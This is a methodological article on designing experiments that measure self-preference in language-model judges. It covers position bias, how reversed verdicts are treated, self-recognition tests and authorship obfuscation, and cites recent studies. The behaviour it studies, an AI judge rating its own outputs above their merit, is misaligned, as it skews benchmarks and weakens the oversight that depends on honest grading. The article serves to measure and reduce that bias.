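# Experimental design for measuring self-preference in language model judges

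## What self-preference is and why counting self-votes does not measure it

Researchers and developers use large language models to grade text as well as to write it. A model that grades text is called a judge. It receives a question, one or more answers and some instructions, and it returns a score or a choice. The models whose answers it grades are the candidates, and the judge is often one of them. Self-preference is the extra support a judge gives an answer because the answer is its own, beyond what the answer's quality and its place in the prompt explain.

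Language model judges became popular because human grading is slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested judges on open-ended questions and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Judges have since been used well beyond benchmarks, including to label training data, screen outputs for safety and choose between reasoning steps (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *From Generation to Judgment*).

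The harm from self-preference depends on how the judge is used. On a benchmark, it raises the ranking of the judge's own model. In training, a judge's scores can serve as another model's reward. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) point out in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that a judge that scores similar models higher provides weaker supervision, and that the bias may grow when a model learns from its own feedback. The same weakness affects oversight, where one model checks another's output for errors or harm.

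### How a judge delivers a verdict

In pairwise judging, the judge sees a question and two answers, marked A and B, and names the better one (some prompts allow a tie). In single-answer judging, it sees one answer and scores it, say from 1 to 5. Zheng and colleagues note a drawback of each format. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates, so 10 candidates make 45 pairs per question and 20 make 190. Single scores can miss small differences, and they tend to shift when the experimenter changes the judge. A judge can also rank a whole list at once, and the ranking can be converted into pairwise choices. For example, a judge that ranks its own answer third out of eight has placed it above five others and below two.

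A verdict of "A" doesn't show how close the call was, but the judge's token probabilities do, if the experimenter has access to them. Suppose that at the point where the judge states its verdict, it gives the token "A" a probability of 0.54 and "B" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Dividing A's probability by the total for the two letters gives a preference for A of 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60. Panickssery and colleagues measured preference this way, asking twice with the order swapped and averaging the two results. When the judge scored a single text, they weighted each possible rating by its probability. A judge that puts 0.05 on "3", 0.60 on "4" and 0.35 on "5" then gives a score of 4.3, although its most likely reply is "4".

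The method works best when the judge answers immediately. If the judge writes out long reasoning first, the final letter mostly repeats a conclusion the judge has already written, so the letter's probability tends to be near 0 or 1. In that case, counting verdicts over repeated runs is usually better.

### Three terms behind one vote

The obvious way to look for self-preference is to measure the self-vote rate, which is how often a judge picks its own answer. Expressing this rate in log-odds makes it easier to see which factors affect it.

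The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a judge picks its own answer 62% of the time, the odds are 0.62 / 0.38, or 1.63. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of that ratio, here 0.49. A rate of 27% has a log-odds of −1, 50% has 0, 73% has 1 and 88% has 2. The scale has no upper limit, so it suits influences that add up. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds moves a judge from 50% to 62%, but only from 95% to 97%, because 95% is already close to the 100% limit.

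On this scale, a simple model of a pairwise vote has three parts:

- own answer shown first: log-odds of picking it = d + b + p
- own answer shown second: log-odds of picking it = d + b − p

The quality gap d is how far the judge would lean towards its own answer on merit alone, and it is negative when the other answer is better. The self term b is self-preference. The position term p is the judge's lean towards whichever answer comes first. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical guide from the UK AI Security Institute, uses the same additive form for pairwise choices, with one term for the pair of models and another for a general lean towards whichever is listed first. Its method for detecting self-bias applies to scores for individual answers and uses a separate term for each combination of judge and candidate. Adding a self term to the pairwise version gives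 the model above. This model is a simplification, since p, for example, may well differ from question to question.

Now take a judge with a self-vote rate of 62%. Any of these would produce it:

| What is going on | d | b | p | Own answer shown first | Self-vote rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its answers are better | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | any share | 62% |
| It favours its own answers | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | any share | 62% |
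| It favours the first position | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 76% of the time | 62% |
| Its answers are worse and it favours them strongly | −0.60 | 1.09 | 0 | any share | 62% |

In the third row, the judge picks its own answer 73% of the time when that answer comes first and 27% when it comes second. Because its answer comes first in 76% of comparisons, it votes for itself about 62% of the time overall. A p of 1 is plausible. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight judges with both orders equally common, and the first answer won 77.8% of the time, which would mean a p of about 1.25 for evenly matched answers. The last row is the most worrying, because an impartial judge would pick those answers only 35% of the time.

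Judging each pair in both orders gives two equations in three unknowns. Half their difference is p and half their sum is d + b, so swapping the order isolates p but does not separate d from b. More votes from the same judge cannot separate them either. The experimenter needs a quality reference, which is a stand-in for true quality such as an answer key, human ratings or other models' verdicts.

If outside judges, unrelated to either author, pick the same answers over the same rivals 55% of the time, their log-odds is 0.20 and b is 0.49 − 0.20 = 0.29. If they pick those answers 70% of the time, their log-odds is 0.85 and b is −0.36, which means the judge favors its own answers less than outsiders do, even though it votes for them 62% of the time. The subtraction assumes that outsiders see quality as the judge would if the text were not its own. Much of the disagreement in this field is about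 whether a particular stand-in for d meets that assumption.

Self-vote counts mislead in this way on real data. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, and Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above 18.8%. A count of self-votes would therefore suggest that Opus is strongly biased and that Qwen, if anything, underrates itself, but the judges as a group also ranked Opus best and Qwen worst. When the paper compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the other seven judges' rankings of that same answer, all eight judges had ranked their own answers higher than the others did. The difference was 0.32 places for Qwen, 0.97 for Opus and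 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol had a lower self-vote rate than Opus. These figures also need careful interpretation, because the other judges already placed Opus's answers about second on average, so Opus could hardly have raised them by more than one place.

Single scores mislead too. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the model Kimi K2.6 scored its own work 1.09 points above other models' work on a seven-point scale. Nearly every other judge also put Kimi's work among the best, so the gap may at least partly reflect the quality of the work.

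### Four questions that share a name

Researchers use "self-preference" for at least four findings, and evidence for one says little about the others.

A judge may favour its own text even when blind, that is, when nothing in the prompt says who wrote what. We can test this by comparing blind verdicts on the same answer from the model that wrote it and from judges that did not. Any difference has to come through the text itself, by way of style, wording or choice of content. The rankings of physicians' questions are a test of this kind, and they showed an average lift of 1.22 places out of a possible seven.

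An experimenter can separately measure the effect of telling a judge "this is your own answer" by giving it the same text twice, once labelled as its own and once as another model's, whether or not the judge wrote it. Because d is the same both times, the label accounts for any difference in the scores. Blind and labelled results can differ. Chae and colleagues had ten models score sets of story ingredients that the models had selected from a fixed list, so that no judge could rely on writing style. Blind self-preference disappeared after the team controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. With labels, all ten judges scored selections higher when the label said "your own", regardless of which model had made them. However, when Ansari and colleagues put true model names on the medical answers, the average lift fell slightly,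 from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

Family preference is the extra support a judge gives to answers from other models by its own developer or in its own series. Measuring it requires comparing a related judge with unrelated ones on the same answer, excluding every answer the related judge wrote. Ansari and colleagues report a family lift of 1.27 places, but their same-family average includes the model that wrote the answer, so they cannot tell how much of the lift is family preference. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, no judge saw its own text, and a candidate got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in its own family than from the others. A cruder statistic, comparing how one judge treated different families, mostly reflected which family wrote better answers (a correlation of 0.95).

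Harmful self-preference is when a judge picks its own answer even though that answer is wrong. Measuring it starts with pairs where the quality reference rates the other answer higher. Counting how often the judge picks its own answer in these pairs is not enough, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may pick anyone's wrong answer to it. The experimenter also needs to replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and count how often the judge picks this stand-in. If a judge picks its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the stand-ins 37% of the time, self-preference can explain only the 3-point difference.

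### From "self-enhancement" to a dispute about size

Zheng and colleagues called the effect "self-enhancement bias", a term they took from research on social cognition. They compared each model's win rate under a model judge with its win rate under human raters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models. Because the data were limited and the differences small, the team said it could not determine whether the bias existed. Later papers often cite the study as having found the bias.

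Panickssery and colleagues studied the question the next year, using GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as writers and judges of news summaries. They use "self" in what they call a prosaic sense, meaning that the same underlying model wrote and judged the text, without implying that the model has any notion of itself. Under this definition, a judge can prefer its own text without being able to recognize it. But the team suspected that self-recognition, a judge's measured ability to tell which text it wrote, drives the preference. To test this, they trained models to be better or worse at self-recognition and checked whether self-preference changed with it.

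They had no quality reference, so they had two models judge each other's summaries against their own. If both judged on merit and agreed about merit, their self-vote rates would add up to 100%, but the rates added up to more. In the terms used above, one judge's log-odds of a self-vote is d plus its own b, and the other's is −d plus its own b, so adding them cancels d. Rates of 62% and 48%, for example, leave a combined self term of 0.41, but don't show how much of it comes from each judge. The method also cannot rule out a genuine difference in taste, where each model writes in the style it rates highest.

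*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) made that possibility more specific. Compared with human raters, judges gave higher marks to text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge can easily predict, whether or not they had written it. On this account, self-preference is mostly a preference for predictable text, and a model's own text is very predictable to it. A blind comparison with outside judges would still count this preference as part of b.

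Other critics questioned the size of the early effect. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge may score its own answers higher than others' because they are better, so the difference in scores can be mistaken for bias. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested judges on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked, and found that strong models mostly favoured their own answers when those answers were correct. The strongest challenge comes from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, in which Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier experiments with other models' inferior answers in place of the judge's own. Over 37,448 comparisons, they found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the preference the same judges showed for these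 substitutes, though they do not deny that the bias exists.

That figure is hard to compare with the medical study, where all eight judges favoured their own work. Roytburg and colleagues looked only at answers that had lost on quality, and their judges were mostly small or older models. Ansari and colleagues tested current models but had no answer key, and their physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows how many of the answers that moved up deserved to.

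## Controlling the order in which answers are shown

The position term p is the easiest of the three terms behind a pairwise vote to control, because the experimenter decides which answer goes first. The experimenter can choose the order at random for each pair and have the judge see it once, or use counterbalancing, in which the judge sees every pair twice, once in each order. Both methods keep position bias from helping one side on average, but neither gives the self-vote rate of a judge that has no position bias.

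Suppose a judge's lean towards its own answers, d + b, is 0.5. Without position bias, it would pick them 62.2% of the time. Now give it a strong lean towards the first answer, p = 2:

- own answer shown first: log-odds 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, probability 0.924
- own answer shown second: log-odds 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, probability 0.182

The average of the two probabilities is 0.553, so position bias has pulled the rate towards 50% even though the orders are perfectly balanced. This happens because the same change in log-odds changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Here, adding 2 to the log-odds raises the probability by 0.302, while subtracting 2 lowers it by 0.440.

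Averaging the log-odds avoids the problem, since (2.5 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.5, which converts back to a probability of 0.622. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for combining human and model verdicts, proves that votes collected in a single order cannot separate a judge's preference from its position bias, however many there are.

This calculation needs a probability for each pair, from the judge's token probabilities or from repeated runs. Extreme values can dominate it (a probability of 0.9999 has a log-odds of 9.2), so it is worth checking how much the result depends on a few pairs. Pooling all the verdicts into one self-vote rate for each order, then averaging the log-odds of the two rates, works only if the pairs are alike. If half the pairs have d + b = 3.5 and half have −2.5, the mean is still 0.5, but with p = 2 the pooled rates are 0.687 and 0.414,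 and averaging their log-odds gives 0.22.

### Random order or both orders

Position bias distorts the results more when the two orders are not used equally often. If the same judge sees its own answer first in 60% of trials, its self-vote rate is 0.6 × 0.924 + 0.4 × 0.182 = 0.627. That is 0.074 higher than the balanced rate of 0.553, although the judge has not changed. (The result is close to 0.622 only because two errors nearly cancel.) The false gain equals the share of own-first trials above one half, here 0.10, times the difference between the self-vote probabilities in the two orders, here 0.742.

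Coin tosses produce such a split fairly often in small experiments. The chance that the judge's own answer comes first in at least 60% of pairs is about 25% with 20 pairs and 3% with 100. The order of answers in a data file can also cause it. RewardBench, a popular collection of answer pairs for testing judges, always lists the better answer first, so Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, randomised the positions before using it. Failed replies can also unbalance the orders, so if a judge refuses or gives an unreadable verdict on a pair in one order, the experimenter should also remove its verdict on that pair in the other order.

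Balance also makes the estimate more precise. With 100 judgments of pairs like those above, choosing the order by coin toss gives the self-vote rate a standard error of 0.050. An exact 50–50 split reduces this to 0.033, whether the experimenter shows 50 pairs in both orders or 100 pairs once each. Showing 100 pairs once each covers twice as many questions with the same number of judgments, which helps when questions differ a lot. But the experimenter can tell whether the verdict on a particular pair depends on the order only by showing that pair in both orders.

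### Four ways to treat a reversal

When a judge picks a different winner after the swap, the experimenter can average the judge's probabilities, call the pair a tie, drop it, or count only answers that win in both orders. This choice can greatly change the result. The table shows the self-vote rate under each treatment for a judge with d + b = 0.5, assuming all pairs are alike and the judge's two votes on a pair are independent.

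| | p = 0 | p = 2 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs that reverse | 47% | 77% | 96% |
| Average the probabilities | 0.622 | 0.553 | 0.509 |
| Count a reversal as a tie (half a win each) | 0.622 | 0.553 | 0.509 |
| Drop reversed pairs | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Count only wins in both orders | 0.387 | 0.169 | 0.029 |

Averaging the two orders and counting reversals as ties give the same result here, because a reversed pair contains one win and one loss. Both methods are conservative because they shrink any preference towards 50% as position bias grows. Counting reversals as ties is still common. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, records a win only if both orders agree and counts every other pair as a tie.

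The two treatments produce different results when the judge's temperature is 0, so that it always returns its more likely verdict. The judge with p = 2 would then pick the first answer every time. Its verdict would reverse in every pair when the order is swapped, and counting those pairs as ties would give a self-vote rate of exactly 0.500. Its token probabilities would still average 0.553, which preserves some of the preference.

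Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much information is lost this way. They used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge on RewardBench and compared its choices with the human ones, giving half credit for ties. Taking a verdict in each order and then combining the verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy, while averaging the probabilities from both orders before taking a verdict gave 73.1%. The two procedures can give different results only when the judge's verdict changes with the order, so the gain must have come from those pairs, where the judge often assigns a higher probability to one verdict than to the other.

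### Why dropping reversed pairs misleads

Dropping reversed pairs looks attractive in the table because the result does not change with p. The reason is that a pair survives only if the judge votes for its own answer twice or for the rival twice. Under the model, the log-odds of the double win against the double loss are the sum of the log-odds in each order:

(d + b + p) + (d + b − p) = 2(d + b)

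The position term cancels, but the judge's lean doubles from 0.5 to 1. A reader who compares 0.731 with an unbiased judge's 0.622 would overestimate the preference. Both d and b double, so a judge that merely wrote better answers would also look more partial than it is.

Discarding pairs with inconsistent verdicts causes a second problem, because the strength of a judge's preference varies between real pairs. Whether a pair is kept depends on the judge's votes, which are what the experiment is meant to measure. Statisticians call this selecting on the outcome. With p = 2, the judge gives consistent verdicts on 73% of pairs where d + b = 3, but on only 21% of pairs where d + b = 0. If the experiment starts with equal numbers of each, the pairs with strong preferences make up 78% of those kept. Different judges are also consistent on different pairs, so their results no longer describe the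 same questions.

Awuni and colleagues estimated family preference at 0.067 when they counted reversals as ties and 0.211 when they kept only consistent pairs. Some of the increase is rescaling, because reversed pairs count as zero in the lower figure. If every judge had kept the same 44.6% of its pairs, dropping the others would have raised the estimate to about 0.15. The rest of the increase most likely reflects a change in the mix of judges, since Qwen kept 58% of its pairs and Gemma only 21%. Awuni and colleagues treat 0.211 as a sensitivity check and say it is neither a corrected estimate nor a bound.

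Counting only wins in both orders has the opposite fault. It makes judges with more position bias appear to have less self-preference. In the table, the rate falls from 0.387 to 0.029 as position bias increases, even though the judge's lean toward its own answers stays the same. The count is hard to interpret without the rival's count. At p = 2, for example, the judge's own answers win both orders in 16.9% of pairs and the rival's in 6.2%. A bias score based on these wins has the same problem.

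Panickssery and colleagues checked their averaged results by discarding the reversed pairs instead, and found self-preference either way, although discarding brought out differences between their two sets of news articles. A sensible default is to average log-odds or probabilities when they are available, count reversed pairs as ties otherwise, and publish the reversal rate next to the result. The experimenter should choose the method before looking at the data, because a choice made afterwards can triple the effect, as it would have in Awuni and colleagues' study.

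### Telling position bias from noise

A reversal does not by itself prove position bias, because a judge with no clear preference between two answers may choose differently on two occasions by chance. Awuni and colleagues derive a limit on how many reversals such noise can cause.

Let r be the chance that the judge picks the answer it prefers, and suppose r is the same in both orders. A reversal happens when the judge picks different answers in the two presentations. This can happen in two ways, each with probability r(1 − r), so the reversal rate is 2r(1 − r). The rate is highest, at 50%, when r is 0.5 and the judge is guessing. Letting r vary from pair to pair doesn't raise this limit, because an average of rates that are each at most 50% is also at most 50%.

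Suppose a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q. If it picks the same position in both orders, it chooses a different answer each time, because the answers have swapped places. Its reversal rate is therefore q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 50% and approaches 100% as q approaches 0 or 1.

In Awuni and colleagues' panel, 55.4% of pairs reversed overall. This is more than independent noise can produce, so at least some of the judges must have been following the slot. The individual rates were 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen. For Gemma, solving q² + (1 − q)² = 0.788 gives q ≈ 0.88 (0.12 is also a solution, but the panel favoured the first answer). The same equation gives q ≈ 0.66 for the overall rate, well below the 77.8% of verdicts that actually went to the first answer. If the judges had followed only the slot, that share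 would have produced reversals on at least 65% of pairs, so the content of the answers must have affected some verdicts.

A judge with a reversal rate below 50% can still have position bias. In the model above, a judge with p = 2 reverses only 38% of the time if d + b is 2.5, because its preference is often strong enough to survive the swap. The direction of the reversals is a more sensitive test. Noise alone should make the judge pick the answer shown first in both orders about as often as the answer shown second in both orders, since each outcome has probability r(1 − r). Under the log-odds model, the ratio of these two counts is e^(2p), whatever the value of d + b. Half the logarithm of the ratio therefore estimates p, even when the reversal rate is well below the 50% ceiling.

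The first studies of self-preference already found high reversal rates. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 reversed on 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 58% and Llama 2 on 89%. Random choice would produce reversals on about 50% of pairs, so noise alone could not explain the rates for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Some later judges also had high rates. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini picked the same slot in both orders on 78.7% of pairs in one set of long answers.

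Inconsistency rates from different papers are not always comparable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, but it counts any case where the verdicts from the two orders don't mirror each other. That would include a win that becomes a tie. With three possible verdicts, noise can cause mismatches up to two-thirds of the time, rather than half, though Llama 3 8B's rate is above this higher ceiling too.

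### Why closely matched answers reverse most

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma et al., 2025), the largest study of the question, collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 judges on 22 tasks, with answers from about 40 models. When given identical prompts repeatedly at temperature 1, most of the capable judges gave the same verdict at least 85% of the time, and the best over 95%, so random variation was not the main reason their verdicts reversed when the order of the answers was swapped. Position bias depended little on the length of the answers and prompts, but it depended heavily on the difference in quality between the two answers, with the least consistent verdicts when the answers were close in quality.

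One weakness of Shi and colleagues' study is that part of the relationship between the quality gap and reversals is built into their measure of the gap. They used the distance of a candidate's win rate from 50%, and they calculated the win rate from the same judge's verdicts, counting reversals as ties. A candidate whose pairs all reverse therefore has a win rate of exactly 50% and a gap of zero, however good its answers are.

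Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoid this problem by using human ratings. They gave six judges pairs of school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading, and pairs of student essays with human marks. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini reversed on 34% of the pairs that humans rated closest (the bottom quarter) and on 4% of those rated furthest apart. The much weaker Gemma 3 4B reversed on 91% and 54%. In both collections, all six judges reversed more often on the closest pairs than on those furthest apart.

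The reversal rate can change even when the position term doesn't. With p fixed at 2, the model predicts reversals on 79% of pairs when d + b is 0, on 27% when it is 3 and on 5% when it is 5. Position decides the verdict only when the judge has no strong preference for either answer. A low reversal rate may therefore mean that the pairs were easy, and two judges' rates are comparable only when measured on the same pairs.

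This matters for self-preference experiments because many of them match answers on quality to remove d. Matching leaves the pairs on which order has the most influence, so an experiment that controls quality well but order poorly can end up measuring mostly the effect of order. At p = 2, showing the judge's own answer first in 60% of trials instead of 50% adds 0.076 to its self-vote rate if d + b is 0, but only 0.026 if d + b is 3.

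Brocai and Becker argue that users worry too much about reversals on close pairs. Mistakes between texts of nearly equal quality do little harm to a ranking, and a judge's consistency on distant pairs predicted its ranking accuracy far better (a correlation of 0.90) than its consistency on close pairs did (0.25). This is good advice for building a leaderboard from widely spaced candidates, but it doesn't apply to measuring self-preference, because a small b is easiest to see between answers of nearly equal merit.

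### Recent estimates for individual judges

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that most judges favoured the first answer. That is no longer a safe assumption. Zhang and colleagues estimated position bias for three judges choosing between news summaries, and all three leaned towards the second. Their bias parameter is half of p as defined here, so their estimates convert as follows:

| Judge | p | Chance of picking the second of two equal answers |
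|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 99% |

The last column leaves out ties, which the judges could also declare. The estimate for DeepSeek is so small that it may be zero. The estimates can be checked by hand from the counts. GPT-4o-mini picked the summary shown second in both orders on 273 pairs and the summary shown first in both orders on 27. Half the logarithm of 27 / 273 is −1.16, almost the same as the full method's −1.14. Haiku picked the summary shown second both times on 794 pairs and the one shown first both times on one pair.

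Yet Haiku 4.5 showed little position bias when Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human verdicts. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the win share of the answer shown first was from 50%. The difference was 4.1 percentage points for Haiku and 4.7 for GPT-4o-mini. Across all the judges, it ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 and GPT-5.4 at 8.3.

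The two papers used different material and different measures, and the summaries may have been closer in quality. A judge that leans towards the first answer on some questions and the second on others can still choose the first about 50% of the time overall, so a small deviation from 50% doesn't guarantee that individual verdicts are stable. The direction of the bias can also change with the material. When GPT-5.4-mini reversed its verdict, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on Brocai and Becker's school texts and 3% on their essays. An experimenter therefore can't subtract a value of p taken from another study, and has to estimate p with the same judge, prompt and pairs as the self-preference result.

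Repeating a comparison in the same order can't replace swapping the answers, because a judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict every time. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost identical verdicts, with reliability above 0.95, although both were among the judges with the strongest position bias.

### Order effects in lists and single scores

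When a judge ranks or chooses from a list of three or more answers, two orders are too few to put every answer in every position. Rotating a list of n answers through n orders puts each answer in each position once, so a list of eight requires eight orders per question. Shi and colleagues tried this with lists of three. GPT-4o chose consistently 68% of the time, compared with 76% for pairs from the same benchmark, and GPT-3.5 did so 34% of the time, compared with 70% for pairs.

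Order can also matter when the judge sees only one answer, because the prompt often includes a rubric, a list describing what each score means, and the judge has to choose an entry from that list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of the entries matters. They scored each text ten times with a five-point rubric, rotating the list forwards and backwards so that every score appeared in every position twice. A judge that ignored the order would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the score in the last position 31.4% of the time and the one in the first position 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

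The usual order from 1 to 5 would then raise Gemma's scores and lower GPT-OSS-20B's. If an experimenter compares how these two judges score an answer Gemma wrote, the difference could be mistaken for self-preference. Comparing scores within one judge removes only some of the distortion, because answers that already score 5 can't score any higher.

The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a judge scored several criteria at once, such as coherence and fluency, moving a criterion up or down the list in the prompt changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points out of five. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

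These shifts can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidates on each question twice, once using the average over rotated rubrics and once using the standard order repeated ten times. The top candidate differed on 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the judge and the dataset. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

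Averaging over several orders is more reliable, and a few orders give most of the benefit. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. In a self-preference experiment, the judge should see the same set of orders for its own answers and for everyone else's.

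## Hiding the author and removing cues from the text

After controlling the order of the answers, an experimenter can study how the self term b affects a vote. Even in a blind experiment, the answers may contain clues to their authors, so the next step is to remove them. Headers, signatures and sentences in which a model introduces itself are easy to delete, but the rest of the text still identifies its author.

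Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written an answer, using their answers to the same prompts. It was right on 97.1% of new answers, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. For four smaller open-weight models, accuracy was 96.3%. It fell only to 93.0% when those models were asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they were asked for plain text without lists or bold type. Shuffling the words of each answer made little difference, so vocabulary alone reveals a good deal about the source. The first token of an answer was enough for about 50% accuracy.

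That classifier was trained on 10,000 answers from each author. Its accuracy shows how much information about authorship the text contains, but a judge may use little of it. A judge that does use it may recognise a text as its own and favour it for that reason, favour wording that it finds predictable, whoever wrote it, or agree with what the answer says. All of these would look like self-preference in a blind experiment. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by asking judges about authorship, retraining the judges and editing the text.

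### Asking a judge which text it wrote

A self-recognition test should take place in a separate conversation from the judging, because asking a judge which answer it wrote tells it that one may be its own, and a verdict given afterwards would no longer be blind. Panickssery and colleagues told each model that some news summaries were its own and some were not, then showed it two and asked which one it had written. They averaged the results over both orders of the summaries, as in their preference test. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its summaries from those of two other models and of human writers.

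A judge can also see one text and answer yes or no. Results from this version are easy to misread. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models had to say whether texts were theirs. With ten authors, a model can reach 90% accuracy by always saying "no". Most of the models did worse than that, although they rarely said "yes". It is better to give the judge's own texts and other texts equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of own texts accepted + share of other texts rejected)

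Suppose a judge labels 5% of its own texts and 1% of all other texts as its own. If it wrote a tenth of the texts, its raw accuracy is 89.6%, but its balanced accuracy is 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of whether models can recognise their own text, with up to 21 models and texts drawn from summaries, conversation, safety questions and code. Accuracy was generally higher with pairs than with single texts. It was also higher when the texts appeared inside the user's message than when the prompt presented them as the model's own earlier replies. These design choices explain much of the disagreement among earlier papers about whether models have this ability. In a self-preference experiment, it therefore makes sense to test recognition on the same pairs and in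 the same layout as the judging.

A harder problem is that models guess authorship from quality. In St. Amand and colleagues' tests, models were nearly always right when the other author was much weaker, and they fell below chance when the other author was stronger. The team also used almost the same prompt to ask which text was better. In the pairwise version, how often a model chose its own text as better explained 61% to 89% of the variation in its recognition accuracy, depending on the type of text. A judge may therefore score high only because it picks the better text as its own. A score far below 50% can have a similar explanation, since a judge that picks its rival's text as its own 80% of the time is reliably telling the two apart.

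Comparing models of similar strength reduces this problem. St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy against an author with the same leaderboard rating. In the pairwise test with texts in the user's message, 21 of 23 model configurations were above 50%, 17 of them clearly. Some recognition probably remains when quality is equal, but a leaderboard rating describes a model's average answer and may not reflect the quality of the particular texts.

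### The 2024 fine-tuning experiment

To test whether recognising their own text causes models to prefer it, Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 articles from each of two news collections and used half of each set for training. For every training article, they paired the model's own summary with one by another model or a person, and trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to output the number of the summary they had written. Both became more than 90% accurate. On the remaining articles, the models that recognised their summaries better also preferred them more, and the relationship was nearly linear. It held when the training and test articles came from different collections.

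Any training might shift a model's preferences, so the team also trained models on unrelated tasks. Some learned to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the one with the better readability score, and others learned to always answer "1" or to answer at random. All of these models fell on the same line.

The team presented this as support for a causal link, but it can also be read as evidence against one. Learning to count vowels should not teach a model to recognize its own writing, so if such training changes recognition and preference together, a third property may be driving both. That property could be confidence, since recognition training made the models' pairwise choices more extreme. It could also be perceived quality. A model that answers "which is yours?" by picking the summary it judges better will show a strong link between recognition and preference even if recognition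 has no effect on its preferences.

The recognition and preference questions also looked alike. Each showed two summaries and asked for a "1" or a "2", so a model trained to pick its own summary when asked about recognition may have kept picking it when asked about preference. St. Amand and colleagues found the same carry-over in three newer models. Recognition training increased how often the models preferred their own text by a median of 25 percentage points when they compared pairs of texts and 7 points when they judged single texts.

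Panickssery and colleagues said that their controls could not fully establish the cause. They suggested editing a model's text so that the model could no longer recognise it, then measuring preference again.

### Replacing two words

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) carried out that experiment with reading-comprehension questions. Five models read passages of about 4,200 words, picked one of four options for each question and gave a short reason. The researchers kept the pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. Each model judged these pairs in both orders, and the researchers dropped judgments that reversed when the order changed. They were most interested in pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, because a judge that votes for itself there does harm. On those pairs, judges tended to prefer the answers they took to be their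 own in a separate recognition test (a correlation of 0.63).

They then had an outside model, Llama 3.3 70B, replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, avoiding any word that appeared in the question. The rival's answer stayed the same. Recognition fell and the judges chose the correct rival more often. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges:

| Judge | Picks the correct rival, before → after | Recognises its own answers, before → after |
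|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

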